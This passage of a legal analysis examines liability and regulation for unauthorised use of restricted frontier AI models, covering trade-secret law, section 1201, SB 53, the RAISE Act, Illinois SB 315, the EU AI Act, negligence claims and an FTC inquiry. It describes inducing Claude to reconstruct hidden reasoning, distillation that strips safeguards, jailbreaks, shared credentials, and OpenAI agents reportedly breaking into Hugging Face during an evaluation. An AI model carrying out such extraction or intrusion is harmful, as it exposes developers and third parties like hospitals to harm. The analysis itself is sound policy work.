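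The decision is controversial even as applied to websites. IPWatchdog's *‘Improper Means’* (2020) called the first ruling's analysis flawed and the authorities it cited of limited value. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, contrasted it with decisions such as *hiQ* that had restricted liability for scraping, though those concerned the CFAA. Proskauer notes that the 2024 court narrowed its holding to avoid casting doubt on scraping in general.

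Hidden reasoning may be a better candidate for a trade secret than the model's general ability. Claude works through a problem in text that Anthropic withholds, and users see a summary. The API supplies a reference to the full text for use in later requests. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. That text is valuable for training, and Anthropic takes steps to conceal it, which the companies allegedly circumvented. A court would still have to decide whether misleading a model counts as misrepresentation, and none appears to have done so.

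*Compulife* may be more useful for deciding who pays. The court held the defendants jointly and severally liable, so Compulife could collect the full award from any one of them, regardless of that defendant's share of the blame. One defendant's role included letting his father use his insurance licence number. A tester who knowingly helps outsiders take a developer's secret could likewise owe the full award.

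### Section 1201 and circumvention

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools designed to do so. A section 1201 claim has an advantage over a contract claim because a successful claimant can choose damages set within a fixed range for each act, without proving any loss. Based on the figures in Microsoft's complaint against Storm-2139, the section 1201 claim alone could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

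To win, a developer must show that the barrier restricts access to a copyrighted work. Copyright in the weights is uncertain, and the replies generally have no human author. Copyright is more likely to cover the programs that run the model, because engineers wrote them, but a user who sends prompts never sees that code. The developer could cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit treated the live experience of playing an online game as a protected work. But people designed the game's scenes, whereas a model generates its replies itself. The same objection applies to Claude's hidden reasoning, even though Anthropic encrypts it.

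The developer must also show circumvention, and courts disagree about whether using someone else's password qualifies. A federal judge in New York held in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004) that it does not, because the barrier worked as its owner intended by admitting a valid password. A California judge disagreed in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). The buyer of a stolen key and the outsiders who borrow a contractor's login could therefore win or lose depending on where the developer sues. A customer approved under a false identity has a stronger defence, since the developer issued the key. An analyst who uses a genuine key for a forbidden purpose has not circumvented anything.

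Section 1201 fits a jailbreak even less well, because a jailbreak changes what the model writes without opening a locked work. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. It reasoned that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from the companies that control the platforms, not from section 1201.

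### The developer's loss and the public's danger

Anthropic presents distillation as a danger to the public as well as to its business. A model trained on Claude's outputs can learn Claude's skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests. In September the company said its research had found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect is.

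Zhipu allegedly tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up when the model's safeguards degraded the results. It then allegedly switched to an older Claude model and a rival American one because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a different concern about safeguards from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who warned that distillation could remove protections meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

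Trade-secret law gives no weight to either concern. Suppose a company distils a model's skill at writing advertisements and takes $50 million of the developer's business. If the company took a trade secret, the developer has a very large claim, although nobody is in danger. Suppose an outsider uses $20 of the developer's computing time to get a restricted model to produce an exploit that shuts down a hospital. The developer has lost $20 and the hospital may have lost millions, but the hospital cannot sue for misuse of the developer's secrets because it does not own them. Section 1201 is only slightly broader. It allows anyone injured by a violation to sue, but the violation must involve a barrier around a copyrighted work.

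A public prosecutor brings the criminal case, but the elements of the offence still concern commerce. A person who takes a model's secrets to cause harm, without intending anyone to benefit economically, has not committed the ten-year offence.

Enforcing a developer's rights can still protect the public, because a court order that stops a rival from using a distilled model also takes an unsafe model out of service. But the developer decides whether to ask for that order, and it may prefer a payment or a licence that leaves the model running. The order would also have to come early, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, and no court can recover every downloaded copy.

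## Duties that frontier AI laws place on developers

Frontier AI laws make developers accountable to a public authority for how they manage serious risks, whereas contract and trade-secret law let the developer decide whether to hold anyone accountable for unauthorised use. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a frontier AI law. The EU requires developers to protect their most capable models against unauthorised access. The three American states impose almost no duty to keep unapproved people out of a restricted model. Their laws concentrate on model weights and mostly require a report only after serious harm.

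### What the four laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face the Act's civil penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI are well above the revenue threshold, and their leading models of 2026 presumably exceed the computing threshold.

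A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

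- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost identical definitions, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

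Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out detailed commitments that a provider can adopt to show compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

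| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | From January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | From August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What must the developer secure? | Unreleased weights, by methods it describes in its framework | As in California | As in California | The model and its infrastructure, including against unauthorised access |
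| What must it report? | Access to, or changes to or theft of, weights that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight | As in California | As in California | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
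| How soon? | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it? | The Attorney General | The Attorney General; a new state office for registration duties | The Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration duties | The European Commission |
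| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $600 million in the EU under Article 101 if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In California it would owe at most $1 million for each violation, or about half an hour's revenue. The state figures are also ceilings, because the court must consider how serious the violation was.

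### Securing the weights or securing access

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address. The closest to unauthorised use is the developer's practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York and Illinois use the same words. An outsider who sends prompts through a vendor's system neither changes nor moves the weights, so this provision does not cover the contractor case or any of the other three test cases.

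The provision also sets no minimum standard of security. The developer must describe its approach and follow it, so a company can comply with only modest security. New York requires somewhat more, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

The three acts do not define "unreleased", and it is unclear how the word applies to restricted models. They do define "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in this sense when it gave Project Glasswing's partners access. Giving a vendor's testers access for evaluation would not count. If "unreleased" means "not yet deployed", a restricted model's weights lose this protection as soon as the developer gives the first approved customer access. It would be more sensible to read "unreleased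 weights" as weights that the developer has not published.

EU law goes further. Recital 115 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, lists "unauthorised access", model theft and circumvention of safety measures among the dangers that cybersecurity should address. It suggests protecting weights, algorithms and servers with measures including "cyber and physical access controls". Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one makes it hard to argue that Article 55 covers only weights.

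Developers that have signed the Code accept the same point in Commitment 6, where they promise enough protection to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft at an acceptable level. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. The developer of a restricted model limited access because it thought the model unusually capable, so this exemption is unlikely to apply.

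A lapse at a vendor would not by itself prove a breach of Article 55, because the duty is only to provide adequate protection. The Commission would have to examine how the outsiders got in. The developer would have a good defence if one tester defeated a careful system by sharing a screen with friends, but a poor one if every tester's credential opened every unreleased model to anyone who guessed where it was. The public accounts of the Mythos Preview incident do not make clear which case it resembled more.

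Article 55 also applies only if the developer has placed the model on the EU market. A developer does that if it supplies the model for use in the EU as part of a business, even without charge. It is unclear whether Anthropic's restricted programme had any participants in the EU in April 2026. A developer that offered a restricted model only to American companies could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

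### Whether unauthorised use without known harm is reportable

Suppose that five people use a restricted model through a vendor's system for three weeks. They build websites, copy no weights and attack nobody. The developer then discovers them. In California it must report the episode only if it was a "critical safety incident", and none of the four kinds fits:

- Access to weights. The Act covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes to them or theft of them, if the result is death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, and the group probably did not access the weights in the relevant sense.
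- Catastrophic harm. No catastrophic risk has materialised.
- Loss of control. The developer lost control over who was using the model, but the Act seems to mean control over what the model does, and it again requires death or injury.
- Deception. The Act covers a model that deceives its developer in order to escape oversight. Users who choose harmless prompts to avoid detection are deceiving the developer, but the model is not.

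New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so the hypothesis that these laws do not cover quiet unauthorised use is correct for all three states. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois do not change this, because they apply only when there is something to report.

The definitions also exclude much more serious events. If a thief copied all the weights of a restricted model and kept them, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until it led to injury, death or catastrophic harm. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights does not become one until it has caused such harm.

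Suppose instead that one of the five used the model to write an exploit, shut down a hospital's computers with it, and a patient died. Whether the developer must report this in California depends on what counts as access to the model's weights. On a narrow reading, the attacker never had access, because the Act defines weights as numerical parameters and the attacker saw only text. On a broad reading, anyone who runs a model without permission gains indirect access to its weights. The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better. If it is right, the death is not reportable in any of the three states, because one death is well short of 50 casualties and a person directed the attack.

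The requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight matters particularly for cybersecurity models. If an outsider used a restricted model to cause $2 billion in damage but chose the targets and supervised each step, the incident might fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. It would be more likely to count if the outsider gave the model a broad goal and left it to work alone. The developer's duties could therefore depend on how closely an unauthorised user supervised the model, even if the user's access and intentions were the same.

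OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The intrusion triggered no mandatory report because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Nobody was physically hurt, and the breach occurred during an evaluation. A few unauthorised users making websites with a model are much further from meeting the definition.

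New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with broader wording in June 2025. It counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the circumstances gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that this version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced the definition of a safety incident with California's and cut the fines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her signature on the final version to 27 March 2026, eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

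The developer in the example might have had to report under the earlier wording. A regulator could have argued that strangers with access to a model built to find software flaws obviously increase the risk of serious harm. The developer could have replied that websites are not evidence of increased risk. Amendments also narrowed California's bill before it passed. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that they added the condition that access to weights or loss of control must result in death or bodily injury.

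The narrower definition serves the California legislature's stated purpose badly. That purpose was to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the definition mostly covers incidents that have already caused death or injury. An intrusion that harms nobody can reveal a weak point while there is still time to fix it. There is still a reasonable case for the narrower definition, because credentials leak constantly and a state office that received a report of every shared password would struggle to notice the important ones. Reports also create a risk by describing weaknesses that other people could exploit.

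The same facts come closer to qualifying as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, which defines one by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Five people building websites cause none of these. The hospital attack would clearly qualify, because the Act includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly.

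The Code complicates this result. Signatories must report some disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and, according to the law firm BCLP, a serious cybersecurity breach within five. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, property or the environment and violations of fundamental rights. A breach may be serious because of what the intruders could access, even if they did little with it. On that view, the Commission could expect a report about unauthorised users who had access to one of the world's most capable hacking tools for three weeks.

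A signatory could object that the Code only helps providers comply with the Act and cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins observes that the Code leaves the reporting criteria open, which gives providers some leeway. Reporting would be the safer course. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission reasons that providers should track information about the lead-up to a serious incident before one happens, because that information is scattered and easily lost.

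### Vendors, access holders and users

None of these laws places a duty on the vendor whose contractor let the outsiders in. The American acts apply to whoever trained the model, so they do not cover a vendor that supplies testers or a bank that uses a restricted model to check its own software. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes SB 53 as unusual because it regulates the companies that develop models and not the businesses that deploy them.

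Some access holders and hosts are also frontier developers, but this adds little to their duties for models they did not train. Google, for example, trains large models and also hosts Claude on its cloud service. SB 53 requires Google to report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", which would not include Claude because Anthropic trained it. If an intruder reached Claude through Google's systems, any duty to report would fall on Anthropic, even though Google might have better records of the incident.

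One provision in New York appears broader, but it is unlikely to cover a host or vendor. It allows fines of $1,000 a day against "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and Illinois has a similar rule. A cloud company that hosts a model could be said to operate it, but in both states only large frontier developers have to file the statement, and the fine is for failing to file one "as required". The fine also does not depend on who uses the model.

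The acts affect vendors indirectly. From 2028, Illinois auditors must assess a large developer's internal controls, including how its contractors implement them. If an auditor found that a vendor let testers share accounts, it could criticise the developer in its report, which the developer must publish with suitable redactions. The developer would then have a reason to demand better security from the vendor, but could do so only through their contract.

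New York's act also says that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that another person was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. A developer facing a penalty could therefore blame its vendor. The vendor would not become liable under the act, so if the argument succeeded, there might be nobody to pay the penalty.

The American acts place no duties on users. The EU's AI Act regulates some organisations that use AI professionally, mainly for high-risk purposes such as recruitment, but its Article 55 applies only to providers. An access holder could become a provider by substantially modifying the model, but developers of restricted models generally prevent this. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* criticises the Act for leaving much of the malicious use of AI to national and sector-specific laws. The outsiders in the contractor case therefore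 fall under ordinary computer-crime law, which already covers them better than a new duty to file reports would.

### Promises in developers' safety frameworks

SB 53 offers a less direct way to hold a developer accountable for its access controls. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework, including commitments it made voluntarily. If the framework promises that only vetted users will reach a dangerous model and the developer doesn't vet them, California's Attorney General can sue even if nobody has been hurt and no critical safety incident has occurred. New York will allow the same from January 2027, and Illinois from 2028.

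Developers had made promises of this kind before the laws required frameworks. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls provided equivalent assurance. Its examples of these controls included vetting users, securing access, monitoring and keeping logs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed trust-based access among the safeguards the company might use against malicious users. Under both documents, the company decided which controls were sufficient.

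Such wording is hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The researchers found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often left important decisions to the company's discretion, and noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

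These scores measure what the documents promised, not how well the companies protected their models, and some companies have since rewritten their documents, including Anthropic in February 2026. A low score is therefore only weak evidence of poor security, but it is good evidence that a prosecutor would struggle to identify a broken promise. The law may encourage vagueness, since developers that promise less are less likely to break a commitment. A developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear explanation.

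In the Mythos Preview case, the outsiders' access does not obviously breach Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because by Anthropic's account the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic also treats that policy as voluntary, and in December 2025 it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. The Attorney General would have to find a promise about access in that framework and show that the vendor arrangement fell short of it.

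OpenAI may face more legal risk over GPT-6 Astra. It restricted the model's advanced security functions after rating it Critical, so the restriction looks like a mitigation adopted under its Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 requires OpenAI to describe and follow. The Attorney General would have a plausible case if OpenAI gave applicants access to those functions without checking the applicants, but a much weaker one if a single forged application passed a careful check.

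Developers can also be fined for what they say about their controls. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer would probably break this rule if it announced that only vetted partners could use a dangerous model while knowing that others were using it too. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's statement in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access is hard to fault on that basis.

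The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these frameworks. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement on self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. A signatory could make part of it enforceable by writing the same promise into its framework, because the state laws would then apply.

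### How an authority would learn of a breach

Even a clear commitment is hard to enforce if the enforcer never learns that the developer broke it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stronger regulation, but its description matches the text of the Act. In the Mythos Preview case, the public learned of the unauthorised access because a member of the group that gained it talked to Bloomberg.

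SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents and reports a violation of the Act to the Attorney General. The chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the chapter on reporting, because it includes access to weights that results in property damage. The broader definition affects which employees are protected, not what the developer must report. The protection does not cover a vendor's freelance tester, who is not the developer's employee but may be the first to notice that colleagues are sharing access.

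Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but need not review those from anyone else. An outsider's tip about unauthorised use would not count as a report of a critical safety incident unless the use involved serious harm.

Audits in Illinois will give the authorities a better source of information. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The audit covers the framework and the transparency reports but not the separate duty to report incidents. An auditor would therefore look for unauthorised use only if the framework included promises about access.

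The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had no such powers. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The Illinois act also lets developers redact what they publish, but the auditor sees the originals before judging compliance.

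New York has the most room to extend its rules without new legislation. The office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the RAISE Act may consider further reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require reports of unauthorised use. A developer would probably object that the legislature had removed unauthorised use from the act and that the office cannot restore it by regulation. The office could answer that the legislature narrowed one definition but expressly allowed additional reports.

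By early December 2026, only California and the EU had enforceable frontier AI laws in effect. California's Attorney General had been able to enforce the state's law since January. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and access to models. It is doubtful that the Commission could fine a developer for a lapse that ended before that date. As far as the public record shows, neither authority had penalised anyone over the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

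The public record does not reliably show what regulators know, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. A developer could have voluntarily reported unauthorised use to California's Office of Emergency Services without the public finding out. The office must publish its first annual summary of incidents in January 2027, but the summary will be anonymised and cover only critical safety incidents, so a case like Mythos Preview would probably not appear in it.

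## Developers' liability to victims and to consumer-protection authorities

A fine under a frontier AI law goes to a public authority, so people harmed by an unauthorised user have to sue if they want compensation. Those who have never dealt with the developer or the vendor will usually have to rely on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care.

Suppose an outsider borrows a vendor tester's access to a restricted model. The outsider has the model find a flaw in a Californian hospital's records software and write an exploit for it, then encrypts the hospital's files and demands a ransom. The hospital turns patients away for ten days, loses $8 million in income and spends $3 million restoring its systems. Nobody can find the outsider, so the hospital sues the developer and the vendor. No American court appears to have decided a case like this, and the outcome would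 vary by state.

### Whether the developer owes the hospital a duty

People in California must normally take care not to injure others, but they need not protect strangers from someone else's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court explained that a duty to protect generally requires a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, unless the defendant created the risk. Because the developer has never dealt with the hospital or approved the outsider, the hospital would argue that the developer created the risk by building a powerful hacking tool and making it available through a vendor.

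*Richardson v. Ham* (1955) supports the hospital's claim. A construction company left a bulldozer unlocked overnight, and some drunk young men started it, could not stop it and abandoned it while it was still moving. The California Supreme Court held that the company owed a duty to the people the machine injured, because a bulldozer attracts meddlers and is extremely dangerous in their hands. A year earlier, in *Richards v. Stanley*, the court had found no such duty when a thief took a car with the key in it and hit someone. A model that can break into well-defended systems seems closer to the bulldozer than to the car, particularly when hobbyists look for unreleased models.

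Data-breach decisions offer more recent support. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania health-care company. The state's Supreme Court held that the company owed the employees a duty of care because it had collected their data and stored it without adequate protection. After Paige Thompson stole data from Capital One, a federal judge in Virginia let the bank's customers pursue a negligence claim against Amazon, which only hosted the data.

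The developer's best defence is that the hospital entrusted it with nothing, whereas those companies held their victims' data. A duty to this hospital would extend to everyone who owns a computer. The Georgia Supreme Court refused to recognise a duty that broad in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), even though the agency had disclosed the plaintiff's data. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who caught COVID-19 from him, because the number of possible claims would be overwhelming even though the harm was foreseeable. The hospital could answer that the duty would cover only the few models that developers themselves consider too dangerous for general release.

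The vendor supplied the tester and may have issued the credential, so it had more direct control over the person who let the outsider in. The vendor would argue that it did not know its system gave access to a dangerous model, which would be a good defence if the developer had never told it.

### Whether they were careless

Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that limiting each tester's credential to named models and checking for unusual use would cost a developer $300,000 a year. If these steps would remove a 5 per cent annual chance of an $11 million attack, they would save an expected $550,000 a year, and omitting them would be careless. If the chance were only 1 per cent, the expected saving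 would be $110,000 and the developer would have a good defence. Nobody has reliable figures for P, so both sides would rely on expert witnesses.

The developer's best defence is that it had a careful system and one dishonest tester defeated it. Evidence of individual logins, prompt monitoring and a quick response would support this. The defence would be much weaker if the developer had ignored alerts. In 2014, a federal judge let banks sue the retailer Target for negligence after attackers used a contractor's login to steal card data. The banks alleged that Target had disabled a security feature and missed warning signs.

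The developer would benefit less from showing that other laboratories were equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, although most tugs at the time had none. A breach of a statutory security duty could also be evidence of carelessness, but the American frontier AI laws contain little about access.

The vendor is generally not liable for what a tester did outside the job, and lending access to friends probably falls outside it. The hospital would have to show that the vendor itself was careless, for example by letting its testers share one login.

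### Whether another model would have served as well

The hospital must show that it would probably have escaped the harm if the defendants had taken care. The developer could reply that the outsider would have used another model instead. This may be its best defence, and it becomes stronger as rival models catch up. A hospital attacked in April 2026 could point out that Anthropic had just described Mythos Preview as exceptional, but if the attack came a year later, the developer might be able to list public models with similar abilities.

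A court would have to consider speed as well as ability. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reported on covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The office said the details were not novel, but such plans could otherwise have taken weeks or months. The tests involved explosives, drones and firearms rather than hacking, so they are only indirect evidence. But if the hospital was due to repair the flaw in a week, an attacker using a tool that needed a month would have failed.

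The developer also risks contradicting itself, because it justified restricting the model by saying that others could not do the same things. Its logs could settle the matter by showing whether the model found the flaw or only tidied up code the outsider already had.

### The outsider's crime

The defendants would argue that the outsider's crime, not their carelessness, caused the harm. American courts often follow section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under that section, a third party's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is part of what made the conduct careless. The developer vetted users to keep a hacking tool away from criminals, so a hacker's crime falls within that rule. In *Dittman*, the hackers' crime did not excuse the employer either.

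The developer would do better to argue that too many independent decisions separated its conduct from the hospital's harm. The tester broke the rules, and the outsider then chose to commit extortion. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the link between manufacturer and criminal was remote. In 2023, however, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss cities' claims that Hyundai and Kia had made cars too easy to steal. The hospital would compare a poorly secured model to those cars.

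Courts may soon say more about AI developers' responsibility for users' crimes. Gizmodo reported that families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had sued OpenAI over a mass shooting that ChatGPT allegedly facilitated. Even a ruling for the families might not help the hospital much, because a developer may know more about a user with an account than about a stranger using someone else's login.

### Recovering purely financial losses

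Even if the hospital proves everything else, it may recover nothing because its losses are financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. A federal appeals court took a similar approach in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), where banks sued a supermarket over the cost of a card-data breach.

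The hospital's best reply is that encrypting its files physically damaged its property, and that this damage caused the lost income. Courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance cases, about whether losing data counts as physical damage. Pennsylvania would be a better place to sue, because *Dittman* allows recovery of financial loss when the duty does not come from a contract. A patient injured by delayed treatment would not face the rule against recovering purely financial loss, but would still have to prove causation.

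If the hospital won, the developer could owe far more than its share of the fault. A jury might assign 60 per cent of the fault to the outsider, 20 per cent to the vendor, 10 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to the hospital for slow repairs. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so the hospital could collect $9.9 million from the developer alone. The developer could then try to recover part of that from the vendor, or rely on an indemnity in their contract.

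The hospital's claim is plausible but would probably fail in California unless the hospital can show property damage. Its case on duty and breach is somewhat stronger against the vendor than against the developer, but the vendor may have less money.

### What consumer-protection authorities can do

Public authorities can act without proving negligence or waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC need not prove intent, so if a developer advertises that only vetted users can reach a model while outsiders are using it, the claim may be deceptive even if the developer believed it. But the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers,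 which is easier for a promise about customers' data than for an announcement about a model that consumers cannot buy.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission pursue an unfairness claim against a hotel group that hackers had breached three times. The company could not escape responsibility just because criminals had directly caused the harm.

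*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is even closer to unauthorised use. Neovi ran a website for creating cheques but did not adequately verify that users controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on other people's money. The Ninth Circuit held that Neovi had caused the injury, although it had not intended the fraud. A developer that gave a powerful hacking model to anyone who submitted a plausible application could face a similar claim. The claim would be much weaker if the developer had checked applications carefully and one forgery had got through.

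The FTC's sanctions are limited. It usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of the general ban, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court restricted its power to recover money for consumers. The FTC can order better security, and each violation of an order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. But the order must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down an order to maintain reasonable data security because it was too vague to enforce.

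State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often seek penalties immediately. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes separate suits that eight attorneys general filed on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. These cases concern a public product, but they show that states are willing to treat an AI company's safety claims as ordinary advertising.

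### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC is investigating several AI companies. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. These would let the agency compare what a company promised with what it did, and could cover unauthorised use if the agency treats it as a security incident.

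On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, also reported that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands and that more organisations would receive them later. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

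Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack others, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. His view of developers' liability for harm by unauthorised users, rather than in their own testing, is less clear.

No complaint, settlement or finding from the inquiry appears to have become public by early December. Only two of the agency's five commissioner seats were then filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The head of its consumer-protection work was seeking Senate confirmation as a third commissioner.

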